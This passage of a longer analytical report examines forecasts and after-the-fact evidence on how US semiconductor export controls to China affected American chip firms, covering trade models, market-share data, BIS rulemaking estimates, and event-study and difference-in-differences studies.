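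Much less evidence supports the other half of the feedback, in which lower research spending leads to lost sales. Varas and Varadarajan relied on the history of telecoms equipment. In 2000, three North American companies, Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, led the world market with combined revenue of about $100 billion. After the dot-com crash, their revenue fell by 45 per cent in five years. They kept spending 12 per cent of it on research, so their combined research budget fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion. Chinese rivals with cheaper products had about 20 per cent of the market by 2008 and 38 per cent a decade later, and European competitors eventually bought all three firms.

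The case shows that a firm can lose revenue, then cut research, then lose market position. It doesn't show how much the research cuts contributed to the loss of market position, because the Chinese firms were also competing on price. The three companies also had no booming market elsewhere to replace the revenue, whereas Nvidia has had one since 2023.

Researchers can test whether revenue affects research by comparing firms affected by the controls with unaffected firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, cites a CSIS analysis of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation.

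### Trade models in which the country gains

The BCG and ITIF models estimate chip firms' losses. Economists who model trade between countries usually estimate the effect on national income instead, and some have found that a country could raise its own income by damaging a rival's chip industry.

Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, modelled two economies, the United States and the rest of the world. They called any policy that lowers foreign productivity "sabotage", and their main example was American restrictions on China's chip industry.

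In the basic version of the model, each product comes from wherever it is cheaper to make. If a policy makes foreign chip factories slightly less productive, they still make the chips, but Americans pay more for them. If it makes them so unproductive that American factories become cheaper, production moves to the United States. This increases demand for American workers and raises their wages relative to foreign ones. Imported goods then become cheaper relative to American pay, which economists call an improvement in the terms of trade. However, the American factories make the chips less efficiently than the foreign ones did before the policy.

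The size of the gain depends on the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch to another country's goods when relative costs change. If they switch easily, American wages can't rise far before the United States loses other exports.

For chips, Liu and colleagues used a version in which American and foreign chips are imperfect substitutes. They assumed that chips make up 0.5 per cent of consumption and that the United States imports 57 per cent of its chips. The table applies their formula to these and their other inputs:

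| Share of American chip imports that moves to US production | Change in US real income, trade elasticity of 2 | Change in US real income, trade elasticity of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | −0.03% | −0.04% |
| 50% | −0.03% | −0.07% |
| 100% | +0.19% | +0.02% |

US national income is about $30 trillion a year, so the best outcome is worth about $55 billion, while moving half of the imports home costs $9 billion to $20 billion. The country breaks even only if about 71 per cent of imports move home with the lower elasticity, or about 97 per cent with the higher one.

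Controls on China alone are unlikely to achieve this. Liu and colleagues put China's share of the world chip market at 22 per cent, well above the SIA's count of sales by Chinese firms. Even if China supplied 22 per cent of American chip imports and all of that production moved to the United States, the first row of the table shows a small loss. Some of it would move to Taiwan or South Korea instead, and the model leaves them out because it has only two economies. To reach the profitable part of the table, the United States would have to move home the production of many of the chips it now buys from allies.

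The result also doesn't contradict the BCG forecast, because the model could not show the kind of loss BCG predicted. In the model, competition keeps every firm's profit at zero, no firm does research, foreign governments do not retaliate, and there is no ban on American sales to China. In slides on the paper, Liu and colleagues listed allied trading partners, changes over time and economies of scale among the features that later work could add.

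*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) models the spread of ideas between countries, which Liu and colleagues left out. In its version of decoupling, the cost of trade between an Eastern and a Western bloc rises by 160 percentage points, so a seller has to send 1.6 more units than before for every unit that arrives. This hurts the Eastern countries' productivity whether the increase applies to all industries or only to electronics. A forecast for American firms would also need an estimate of what they lose when ideas stop flowing from East to West.

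### Comparing the forecasts with market share

Market share is a better test of BCG's forecast than dollar sales, because the model holds the world market at its 2018 size of $474 billion, and by 2025 the market had grown to about $796 billion. American firms' sales of $425 billion that year were more than twice the $190 billion in the status quo scenario, but most of the difference comes from market growth, which the model does not forecast.

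Varas and Varadarajan expected most of the status quo effect within two to three years, so the American share should have been near 40 per cent by about 2023. It was about 10 points higher:

| Source | American share of world chip sales |
|---|---|
| BCG baseline, 2018 | 48% |
| BCG status quo forecast | 40% |
| SIA's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* (2021) | 47% |
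| SIA (2024), for 2023 | 50.2% |
| SIA, for 2024 | 50.4% |
| LaRocca, for 2025 | 53.4% |

The 2025 share was the highest since 1984. The BCG baseline uses data from the research firm Gartner, and the SIA's series combines several sources, so their levels may differ by a point or two. But the SIA's figures rose over the period when BCG expected a fall of 8 points.

Changes in the product mix can also move the share by several points. Firms outside America make most memory chips, and sales of these chips rose by 79 per cent in 2024 as the market recovered from a slump. If memory sales had stayed at their 2023 level, the American share in 2024 would have been about 54 per cent instead of 50.4.

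Nvidia is the more serious complication, because its success in AI could be hiding a decline in the rest of the industry. Its revenue more than tripled in the two years to January 2026. The SIA does not break its totals down by company, so any comparison without Nvidia has to combine the SIA's figures with Nvidia's accounts, and the two don't match well. Nvidia's revenue rose by $70 billion in 2024, but the SIA reports that world sales of logic chips and microprocessors rose by about $46 billion. Nvidia also sells complete systems, and the SIA evidently doesn't count everything it sells as chip sales by an American firm.

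The table therefore removes Nvidia in two ways, assuming that either all or half of its revenue is in the SIA's totals.

| Year | American share | Without Nvidia, if the SIA counts all its revenue | Without Nvidia, if the SIA counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| 2024 | 50% | 38% | 45% |
| 2025 | 53% | 36% | 46% |

Removing half of Nvidia's revenue leaves the other American firms' share roughly steady and well above BCG's forecast of 40 per cent. Removing all of it puts their share below the forecast. The SIA's product figures make the first calculation more plausible but don't settle the matter. Nvidia clearly accounts for most of the rise since 2023, and the other American firms together gained little or no share.

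Even a fall in the American share would not show that the controls caused it, since the recovery in the memory market alone took more than three percentage points off that share in 2024. Leaving out Nvidia also excludes the chip designer with the largest reported losses from the controls.

The American share of the Chinese market provides a more direct test, because BCG forecast that American firms would lose 55 per cent of their sales to Chinese customers. According to the CSIS figures given earlier, American firms supplied 53.4 per cent of China's chip purchases in 2022 and 50.7 per cent in 2024. These figures include chips that foreign brands buy for their Chinese factories, which could hide some losses among Chinese customers. Still, a fall of under three percentage points is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies replacing more than half of their American chips.

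BCG's forecast for Chinese firms at first looked more accurate. BCG predicted that their share of the world market would rise from 3 to 7 per cent, and SIA (2024) put it at 7.2 per cent in 2023. The next edition put it at 4.5 per cent for 2024. That would mean their sales fell by a quarter while the world market grew by a fifth, so the SIA probably changed how it counts them.

### Scenarios that never happened, and what the models left out

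BCG's forecast for a full ban can't be checked against results, because Washington never imposed one. Long's scenarios, in which American firms suddenly lose between a tenth and all of their $77 billion of 2024 sales in China, can't be checked either. Nvidia lost between $5 billion and $27 billion of sales in the year to January 2026, depending on the counterfactual, or 7 to 35 per cent of that total. Those losses could match either of Long's two mildest scenarios, but they don't test the model, because the American rule was not the only obstacle to the sales.

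Only the status quo scenario came close to happening, and the match is loose. The Entity List stayed in force and grew, but Varas and Varadarajan assumed that American firms would stop selling anything to listed companies, when the 2019 rules still let those firms sell many chips made abroad with less than 25 per cent American content.

After 2022, Washington banned a few very powerful products for all Chinese customers and left most others on sale, an approach that neither BCG scenario describes. The status quo scenario assumes that Chinese companies outside the Entity List would not replace any American graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, because American firms had more than 90 per cent of that market. Nvidia went on to lose most of its Chinese business in those chips.

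Both models also assume that foreign firms can freely sell China what American firms cannot. BCG assumed that these firms would keep access to American design tools and machines, and Long assumed that Washington would not apply its rules to foreign-made products. In practice, the controls cover many chips made abroad with American technology. When no other supplier can fill an order, American firms still lose the sale, but the world market also shrinks, so their share falls less than if a foreign rival had filled it. If nobody had replaced the $83 billion of sales lost in BCG's full-ban scenario, the American share would have fallen to about 37 per cent instead of 30.

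Neither model accounts for firms selling the affected chips elsewhere, which made up for most of Nvidia's losses after the October 2023 rules. Both also leave out firms redesigning products to stay within a threshold and Chinese customers stockpiling before a rule takes effect.

The largest omission was the growth in AI spending outside China, which neither set of authors could reasonably have estimated. In Long's model, American firms earn $396 billion in 2029 without any ban, but they already earned $425 billion in 2025. The world market in the model reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2034, but LaRocca reports an industry projection of $1.5 trillion for 2026.

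## What governments estimated before they acted

The US Commerce Department also publishes estimates with its export rules, but these are of hours spent on paperwork, not lost sales. Whenever BIS, the department's export-control bureau, tightens the controls, it publishes the new rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The explanatory part of each rule ends with a section on "rulemaking requirements", where BIS explains which of the reviews normally required by US law apply to the rule.

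### Hours of form-filling

In its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS forecast 1,700 more licence applications a year. At the government's estimate of 29.4 minutes per form, that comes to 833 hours a year. BIS did not publish that total, because it judged that its existing estimates already allowed for the extra work.

The table sets that rule beside the next three. The hours for licence applications are BIS's counts multiplied by 29.4 minutes.

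| Rule | What BIS expected firms to file each year | Hours | Status under the cost-benefit order |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 1,700 applications | 833 | Exempt, as a military or foreign affairs matter |
| October 2023, chips | 200 applications and 3,000 notifications | 98 and 950 | Significant |
| October 2023, equipment | No count, but less paperwork overall | Not given | Significant |
| December 2024 | 75 applications and about 930 notifications and reports | 37 and about 80 | Not determined to be significant |

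The 3,000 notifications in BIS (2023), the October 2023 chip rule, came from a new exemption that let firms ship some chips to China after notifying the government. In the same rule, BIS admitted that it had received fewer applications in the first year than the 1,700 it had forecast, but it did not give the number. In the companion rule on chipmaking machines, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS expected paperwork to shrink because new exclusions would outweigh the extension of the controls to more countries. BIS (2024) expected only 75 more applications from the December 2024 rule.

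The January 2026 rule on the H200 continued the pattern. Its 28.3 hours for a hundred applications allow only 17 minutes for each one.

BIS makes these counts because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to estimate how long the public will spend on their forms. The act doesn't require them to estimate what a firm loses when the government refuses its application or when the firm never applies, so a low figure doesn't mean that BIS expected the rule to cost firms little.

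### The October 2022 paperwork beside the revenue at stake

To compare the hours with lost sales, suppose that an hour of an export lawyer's time costs $200.

| Step | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| Licence applications a year | 1,700 |
| Time per form | 29.4 minutes |
| Total time | 833 hours |
| Cost at $200 an hour | $167,000 |
| Sales that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA warned they could lose in a year | $5.1–5.9 billion |
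| Fall in American equipment exports to China, 2022 to 2023 | $0.5 billion |

The three equipment makers' warnings add up to at least 30,000 times the paperwork cost, even without Nvidia and AMD. Half an hour is too little for an application that engineers and lawyers have to prepare together. But if each application took 40 hours, the paperwork would still cost only $13.6 million, less than 0.3 per cent of the low end of the three firms' combined warnings.

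Judged by reported revenue in 2023, the warnings were too high. For a more cautious comparison, the last row uses customs figures from the research group Silverado Policy Accelerator, relayed by CSIS, which show exports falling from $6.4 billion to $5.9 billion. That fall is about 3,000 times the paperwork cost. Customs data understate the firms' sales, and the controls may not have caused all of the fall, so $0.5 billion is only a rough indication of their effect.

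As part of its forecast, BIS expected the restrictions on supplying advanced Chinese fabs and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment to lead to 25 applications a year, which would take about 12 hours in total to fill out. Lam and its rivals expected to lose orders from those fabs.

The official paperwork burden can fall even as commercial losses rise. Few firms apply for licenses under a presumption of denial, so the burden is close to zero no matter how many chips they would have sold. The presumption of denial may be one reason BIS received fewer applications than it forecast after October 2022. When BIS made the H200 easier to license in 2026, its burden estimate rose because firms had a reason to apply again.

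### Why BIS did not have to estimate lost sales

Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their significant rules, subject to White House review. The order exempts rules on military or foreign affairs functions, and BIS relied on that exemption for its October 2022 rule. But the exemption does not cover rules on the "import or export of non-defense articles and services". Most AI chips and chipmaking machines are commercial goods that also have military uses, so BIS's reading is open to dispute. BIS gives no argument for it in the rule's closing section.

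A year later BIS designated both October 2023 rules as significant. Agencies can apply that label to rules that raise new policy questions as well as to expensive ones, so the label alone doesn't show that BIS expected large losses. At the time, the order required the fullest analysis only for rules with an annual effect of at least $200 million. Lam alone had expected to lose ten times that from the 2022 rule. Even so, neither closing section estimates lost sales in dollars, though BIS may have given the White House an unpublished assessment. In December 2024 the bureau wrote only that its new rule had "not been determined" to be significant.

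The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that procedure, and BIS cited the exemption in all four rules. The exemption also frees BIS from analyzing the effect on small businesses, because the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires that analysis only when an agency has to publish a proposal. The 2018 Act removes these rules from the ordinary system of court review as well, which makes it hard for a company to challenge one in court for lacking a cost estimate.

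BIS issues interim final rules, which take effect before it collects comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) filed its comments on the October 2022 rule three months after BIS released it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extended the deadline for comments on the December 2024 rule six weeks after BIS issued that rule.

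BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 controls and altered several provisions in response a year later. By then, the equipment makers had already warned investors of their losses and begun to look for other buyers.

### What the 2018 Act asks officials to weigh

Under the 2018 Act, officials should give "full consideration" to the effect on the American economy before they restrict exports. They must also keep evaluating how the controls affect American technological leadership, and apply what they learn when they impose new ones. Every year, BIS must report to Congress on how that year's controls affected the country's scientific and technological leadership. Companies quoted the Act in their comments to BIS on the 2022 rule.

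These provisions don't specify a method. The passages on the economy and on leadership are in the Act's statement of policy, and "full consideration" can mean either a discussion among officials or a calculation. The annual report describes the effects of controls already in force, so it cannot replace an estimate made beforehand.

BIS did not deny any of this in its 2023 reply to the comments. It agreed that industry's views on the economic impact were important and promised to ask the public for evidence before the next annual report. When commenters warned that China might retaliate against American trade, BIS answered that it took such concerns into account but that they "cannot deter" it from protecting national security.

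Many companies had warned that foreign customers would "design out" American products, replacing them with parts beyond the reach of American law. BIS offered no estimate of how much business this would cost. It responded by changing the rules in ways that should reduce the loss:

- If a foreign product outside American control does the same job, BIS will normally approve a licence for the American one. A refusal would cost the American firm a sale without depriving China of anything.
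- Most fabs in China that belong to companies from the United States or close allies get the same presumption of approval.
- American and allied equipment makers that buy simpler parts from China received a general licence until the end of 2025, to give them time to find other suppliers or apply for individual licences.

These provisions show that officials considered the cost to firms, at least product by product. They don't show how large a loss officials still expected or would have accepted.

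Allied governments had to make a similar judgement about their own firms. A foreign machine normally comes under American rules if it contains more than a set share of American parts. In October 2023, BIS cut that share to zero for one class of chip-printing machine bound for advanced fabs, unless the exporting country already controlled such machines. Japan had added them to its export control list that July. A government that did the same could decide for itself which of its firms' sales to block.

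Congress has received arguments about the cost of export controls more often than estimates of it. In the summary of its 2025 briefing, the Congressional Research Service noted that some people wanted the controls on advanced chips removed, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Others argued that looser rules would help China overcome its shortage of advanced chips. The summary has no dollar figure for either choice.

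### Whether an estimate beforehand was possible

One good reason for officials to be wary of a formal cost-benefit analysis is that the benefit, a delay in Chinese weapons design, has no market price. Experts also disagree about how long a delay the controls have caused, so any net figure would depend mostly on a guess about the delay's value.

This objection applies to the benefits, though, and the costs can be estimated separately. If officials had told Congress that the October 2022 rule would probably cost American firms $1.4 billion to $3 billion a year, the range Rhodium Group worked out from public data, members could have asked whether the security gain was worth that much without agreeing on its exact value.

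The other reason is that advance notice invites stockpiling. Commenters asked BIS for more time between publishing a rule and enforcing it. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines for making advanced chips and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Equipment sales support that worry, since Chinese fabs bought heavily in 2023 and 2024 while they expected tighter rules.

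An agency can estimate a rule's cost without announcing the rule. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry representatives, before it issued the October 2022 controls. It could have asked them about sales as well as chip specifications, at some risk of a leak. BIS has also given long notice when it thought the risk was acceptable. According to its *Advanced Compute Resources*, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the next administration withdrew. Chinese buyers already needed licences for those chips, so a delay mattered less than it would have in 2022. Still, the scheme was partly meant to stop them from getting computing power through other countries, and the 120 days gave them time to buy there.

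A government estimate might not have been accurate. Rhodium relied on a market forecast that was about half of what Chinese fabs bought in 2023, and BIS would probably have used similar forecasts. BIS also failed to predict how many application forms it would receive. An official figure of $3 billion in lost sales might have looked absurd a year later, when China was buying more American machines than ever, and opponents of the controls could just as easily have used an overestimate to argue against them.

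Regular checks after a rule takes effect would avoid some of these problems. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, found no sign of such harm but still recommends that governments regularly analyse the economic impact of their controls. Schumacher wants export-control agencies to have enough staff to build their own knowledge of markets and competitors, so that they do not depend on what companies tell them. He also wants them to examine whether American firms lose Chinese customers because of the controls or because Beijing was already building up local suppliers.

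There was little such work to draw on. In 2024, more than a year and a half after the October 2022 rule, CSIS surveyed the evidence and found only one prominent study that measured the effect on American chip firms, which came from the New York Fed rather than the Commerce Department.

BIS is in some ways better placed than outside researchers to do this. Its licence applications show which Chinese customers want which products, which Rhodium had to approximate from fab capacity. BIS would still need to ask companies about sales they gave up without applying for a licence. The law also requires BIS to keep much of its licensing data confidential unless publishing it is in the national interest, so the public would probably see only totals and would have to trust the bureau's account of how it reached them.

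## Measuring the loss afterwards by comparing firms

Economists outside the Commerce Department have tried to measure what export controls have cost American firms. Like forecasters, they can't observe what a firm would have sold without a rule, so they estimate it from other firms. An event study compares a firm's share price with the price expected from the rest of the stock market's movement. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in an affected firm's results with the change at similar unaffected firms.

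The two best-known results seem to contradict each other. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere found that American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies lost $130 billion of market value, along with revenue and jobs. CSIS found that the chip firms affected by the October 2022 rules raised research spending much faster than other chip firms did.

### How an event study works

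A share price reflects the future profits investors expect, so it should fall as soon as they learn of a costly rule. It also moves every day for other reasons, and an event study is meant to remove those movements.

Suppose Marlow, the invented chip designer, is worth $40 billion. During a hundred trading days well before the rule, its shares moved by about 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the whole market. In the days after the rule, the market falls by 2 per cent and Marlow's shares fall by 6 per cent. Based on the earlier pattern, Marlow's shares would be expected to fall by 3 per cent. The remaining fall of 3 percentage points is the abnormal return, equal to $1.2 billion of the $2.4 billion that shareholders lost. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

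News reports usually give the unadjusted fall in market value. Philstar's *Asian chipmakers plunge after US unveils China export controls* (2022) cited a Bloomberg count that chip companies worldwide lost $240 billion in market value after the October 2022 rules. That figure includes the effect of everything else that moved chip shares in those days.

The result also depends on how the economist predicts the normal return. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) examines shares in financial firms connected to Timothy Geithner after news about his appointment as Treasury Secretary. In a simple comparison, shares in firms that appeared in his schedule gained 2.6 to 2.7 per cent more than others over the following days. Allowing for how strongly each firm's shares normally follow the market cut the estimates by 40 to 50 per cent. When the comparison group was a mix of all listed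 companies, weighted to behave like the connected firms, the gain almost disappeared.

### The $130 billion estimate

The New York Fed's estimate comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025). The *Journal of Financial Economics* published a version in January 2026, according to UMass Amherst (2026). Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied what happened to American firms when the Commerce Department put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List, the Unverified List or a list of companies that supply foreign armed forces.

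They found the suppliers in a database of business relationships compiled from company filings, press releases and news reports. It gave them 156 publicly traded suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022. Some suppliers had several events because more than one of their customers was on a list or because officials later added a customer's subsidiaries.

For each event, Crosignani and colleagues estimated how the supplier's shares normally moved from their returns 150 to 50 trading days beforehand. Their prediction allowed for movements in the whole market and for differences between the returns of large and small firms and of cheap and expensive shares. From the day of the announcement to 20 trading days later, the suppliers' shares fell on average by 2.5 per cent more than predicted, or 2.7 per cent when the prediction also allowed for profitability and investment. Most of the fall came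 in the first few days, and there was no clear fall in the ten days before the announcement.

The results varied widely. In a quarter of the events the shares fell by more than 8 per cent, and in another quarter they rose by at least 2.4 per cent. The average would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points if the 250 events were independent, but they are not fully independent, because listing one large Chinese company can affect many suppliers on the same day. The prediction also does not account separately for movements in the chip industry, so bad news about all chip firms on the day of a listing would count as an effect of the listing.

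Investors may also have expected some listings. The Justice Department published its indictment of Huawei in January 2019, four months before the company was added to the Entity List. The estimate would not include any fall in its suppliers' shares at that time.

The $130 billion total is less reliable than the 2.5 per cent. Crosignani and colleagues multiplied the average supplier's loss of $857 million by 156, which gives about $134 billion. At 2.5 per cent, that loss implies an average supplier worth about $34 billion. The median supplier had assets of only $1.9 billion, so a few very large firms account for most of the total, and the calculation seems to assume that their shares fell by the same percentage as everyone else's.

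For example, suppose one supplier worth $1 billion loses 5 per cent and another worth $99 billion loses nothing. The average fall is 2.5 per cent and the average value is $50 billion, so the calculation would give a combined loss of $2.5 billion, when the true loss is $50 million. The error could also go the other way if the largest suppliers' shares fell by more than average. Counting only one event per supplier lowers the total. At $857 million each, 250 events would come to $214 billion, though a subsidiary's later listing probably costs a supplier less than the parent's first listing.

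The $130 billion also can't be compared directly with the annual lost sales that companies report, because it is investors' estimate of lost profit over all future years. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of a firm's yearly profit, an $857 million fall in its market value means they expect it to earn about $43 million less a year.

### How difference-in-differences works

Marlow's revenue fell 6 per cent in the year after the rule, from $10.0 billion to $9.4 billion. Suppose that Tansley, another imaginary chip designer, sold nothing that the rule restricted, and that its revenue grew 4 per cent, from $8.0 billion to $8.32 billion. The two changes differ by 10 percentage points. Ten per cent of Marlow's original revenue is $1.0 billion, the same as the lost sales calculated earlier from an assumed counterfactual.

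The estimate is right only if Marlow would also have grown by 4 per cent without the rule, an assumption economists call parallel trends. If Tansley won some of the customers that Marlow lost, its growth is too high a benchmark and the estimate is too large. If nervous Chinese buyers also left Tansley, the estimate is too small. And if the two firms sell different products, the difference in their growth may have nothing to do with the rule.

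Researchers can't prove the assumption, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule. They also try to compare similar firms. Crosignani and colleagues compared each affected supplier with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry and year, from three years before a listing to three years after.

Because the listings came at different times, the researchers made a separate comparison for each round, using only firms that no listing had yet affected as the comparison group. A simpler calculation could compare newly affected firms with firms already hurt by an earlier listing.

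The table gives the effects from their regression results, converted into percentages where necessary.

| Outcome after a customer's listing | Change compared with similar firms | Probability of so large a result if the true effect were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.3% | Under 5% |
| Cash flow | −1.7 cents per dollar of assets, a fifth of the average | Under 5% |
| Operating profit | −1.6 cents per dollar of assets, a quarter of the average | Under 10% |
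| Employees | −6.7% | Under 5% |
| Capital spending | +0.5 cents per dollar of assets | Over 10% |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on a list | +50% to +75% | Under 10% |
| New Chinese customers | −38% to −41% | Under 5% |
| All customers | −13% | Under 5% |
| American customers | −9% to −11% | Over 10% |

Profit fell by a much larger percentage than revenue, as it did at Marlow. The median supplier, with revenue of about $1.4 billion, lost an estimated $115 million in sales a year. The data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent of revenue.

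Suppliers also found it harder to borrow. Among firms that borrowed from large American banks, affected suppliers had about 47 per cent less in term loans than similar firms, and the banks charged them higher rates and lent for shorter periods.

The 50 to 75 per cent rise in ended relationships covers only Chinese customers that were not on any list. Including listed customers, the rise was 80 to 100 per cent. Both rises are from a low base, since an affected supplier ended about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years. The study's text gives a fall of 60 to 68 per cent in new Chinese customers. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the authors' summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, repeats those figures, but the study's regression results imply a fall of 38 to 41 per cent. Leaving out the minus sign before converting the results to percentages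 gives almost exactly the published figures.

### How far the New York Fed results reach

Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that suppliers replaced their Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries over the following three years. But they counted customer relationships, not sales, so their measure would miss a supplier reselling blocked machines to existing customers, as KLA planned to do in 2022. Suppliers may therefore have resold some of their goods, though the fall in revenue suggests that resale did not make up for the whole loss.

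The 8.3 per cent fall in revenue may be too large for the controls alone to explain. Chinese companies made up about a tenth of the average affected supplier's customers. If they also provided about a tenth of its revenue, a fall of that size would mean that the supplier lost most of its Chinese business, although most of those customers were not on a list. The 13 per cent fall in the number of customers is larger than the whole Chinese share. Chinese customers may buy more than the average customer, which could explain part of the fall in revenue. But the comparison may also include the effects of other troubles at these suppliers, such as weak demand for telecoms equipment, because it matches firms only by broad industry and size. Its industry codes put chip designers in the same group as makers of household appliances.

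Three features of the study limit what it says about the chip rules:

- The company accounts end in 2022. They cover only the last weeks under the October 2022 rules and none of the AI boom that followed. They also miss many later listings. Washington added 183 Chinese entities to the Entity List in 2023 and 308 in 2024, according to Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*.
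- The study measures the effect of listing particular customers, in industries from electronics to machinery. It does not measure rules that restrict a product for every buyer in China, like those on Nvidia's chips. When CSIS reviewed the evidence in 2024, it nevertheless treated the study as an estimate of what the chip controls cost the American chip industry.
- For the accounts and customer links, the main sample leaves out some suppliers because of how their share prices responded. If officials listed a customer several times, the supplier stays in only if its shares fell most at the first listing.

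The share-price condition could bias the results by favouring firms that went on to do badly, because investors sell shares in firms whose sales they expect to fall. But the condition removed only 17 of 156 cases, and Crosignani and colleagues reported similar but noisier results without it. It doesn't affect the 2.5 per cent fall in share prices, which they estimated from all 250 events.

An earlier episode gives some support to their findings on nervousness among suppliers. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied the American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms became less likely to export the restricted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of their other products and less to other countries. Their average payroll fell too. The drop in exports to other countries suggests that firms did not simply redirect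 the blocked goods.

### Research spending at thirty chip firms

In a CSIS study, Andreas Schumacher examined the narrower question of whether the controls had reduced chip firms' ability to innovate. He used managers' statements to investors to sort the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks leading chip shares, into those affected by the Huawei listing of May 2019, those affected by the October 2022 rules, and those affected by neither. Two firms were in both affected groups.

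He then added up each firm's research spending over the two years before and the two years after each event, and averaged the changes within each group, giving every firm the same weight.

| Event | Measure | Affected firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Research spending | About +30% | About +30% |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| October 2022 rules | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

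Patent offices publish applications about 18 months after firms file them, so he could not yet count patents for the later period. In earnings calls after the Huawei listing, he found no manager who said the controls had reduced innovation, though managers seldom tell investors such things.

The AI boom is a confounder in the 2022 figures, meaning that it is linked to both the controls and research spending. The controls targeted chips for AI data centres and the machines for making them, and demand for those products took off within months. The affected firms were therefore also the ones with most to gain from the boom, and they had more money for research. Read as a difference-in-differences result, the figures would mean that the controls raised research spending by 41 percentage points, which hardly anyone believes and Schumacher did not claim.

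The comparison could give a similar result even if nothing had changed in October 2022. A firm whose research spending grows steadily by 30 per cent a year will spend 69 per cent more in any two years than in the two years before, and at 13 per cent a year the increase is 28 per cent. The published averages therefore match what would happen if affected firms had been raising their research budgets by about 30 per cent a year all along and the others by 13 per cent. Yearly figures from before the rules would show whether they had, but the study compares only the two-year totals.

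Schumacher also chose the firms from the index as it stood in September 2024, almost two years after the rules, so any firm that had done badly enough to drop out by then would be missing. With 30 firms in three groups, a few fast-growing companies could greatly change an unweighted average.

A better comparison group would be hard to find. Albertson and colleagues explain that the method needs overlap, meaning unaffected firms that resemble the affected ones. When a rule covers every firm of a certain type, researchers have to use different types of firms to guess how the affected ones would have behaved without the rule. The October 2022 rules restricted the best AI chips whoever designed them, so there was no similar firm still free to sell to China with which to compare Nvidia.

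The AI boom is one of several possible explanations. Schumacher also mentioned government subsidies for chipmaking, which the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea introduced at about the same time. The affected firms kept their most demanding customers, such as TSMC and the American cloud companies, and learned from working with them. Since the largest chip firms have high profits and market shares, they could have kept up their research even if their revenue had fallen.

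### How firms can lose sales and still spend more on research

The New York Fed and CSIS results can both be right, because the boom could have hidden a loss. Suppose the affected chip firms would have raised their research spending by 80 per cent without the controls, and lost Chinese sales cut this by 12 points, to 68 per cent. A comparison with other firms would still show the affected firms' spending growing by 41 points more. Nobody knows whether the 80 per cent is right, and the CSIS figures would be the same if it were 60 or 100. Nvidia's record revenue also hid its lost Chinese sales.

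The studies also measured different things. Crosignani and colleagues looked at sales, profit, jobs and investment in plant at firms in many industries, up to 2022. They did not estimate an effect on research. They found that affected firms cut jobs but not capital spending, which they took to mean that firms still saw good long-term opportunities. Firms that thought this way would probably have protected their research as well. The CSIS figures for the Huawei listing are consistent with this, since affected and unaffected firms increased research by about the same amount. This is the more informative of the two CSIS comparisons because the AI boom had not yet begun, though it covers few firms and the affected ones may also have differed in other ways.

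Neither result shows whether American firms gained or lost ground against foreign competitors. Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, argued in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, that controls harm the firms whose technology they are meant to protect, because those firms cannot easily find other customers. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accepted that the controls reduce sales, but replied that firms should be judged against their competitors. They are less concerned about a missed sale to Huawei than about a foreign rival making that sale. Researchers need data on firms in other countries to judge that argument.

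### Who sold to China instead

The most direct test of the chip rules uses trade figures instead of company accounts. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), examines monthly exports of 32 types of product from January 2017 to August 2024. It studies four rounds of American rules between June 2020 and November 2023 that restricted sales of certain products to any buyer in China. It compares each exporting country's sales of the restricted products to China with its sales of the same products elsewhere and of other products to China.

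This comparison addresses part of the problem in the CSIS study, because the AI boom does not affect the result if it raises chip sales equally everywhere. But the method assumes that Chinese demand would have kept pace with demand elsewhere, and the highest estimates of Nvidia's losses rely on the same assumption.

Bonnet and colleagues estimated that the rules cut American chip exports to China by 21 per cent. The estimate is imprecise. A version that also tested for sales through South-East Asia gave 23 per cent, with a plausible range of 2 to 40 per cent. Neither figure measures the losses of chip designers such as Nvidia, whose products are mostly shipped from Taiwan and so don't appear in American customs records. The same method gives a fall of about 26 per cent in Taiwan's chip exports to China.

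The study found no significant effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment, which agrees with the equipment makers' accounts. Equipment exports to China from the other countries in the study rose by 66 per cent, or about $11 billion a year.

| Exporter of chipmaking equipment to China | Estimated change after the American rules |
|---|---|
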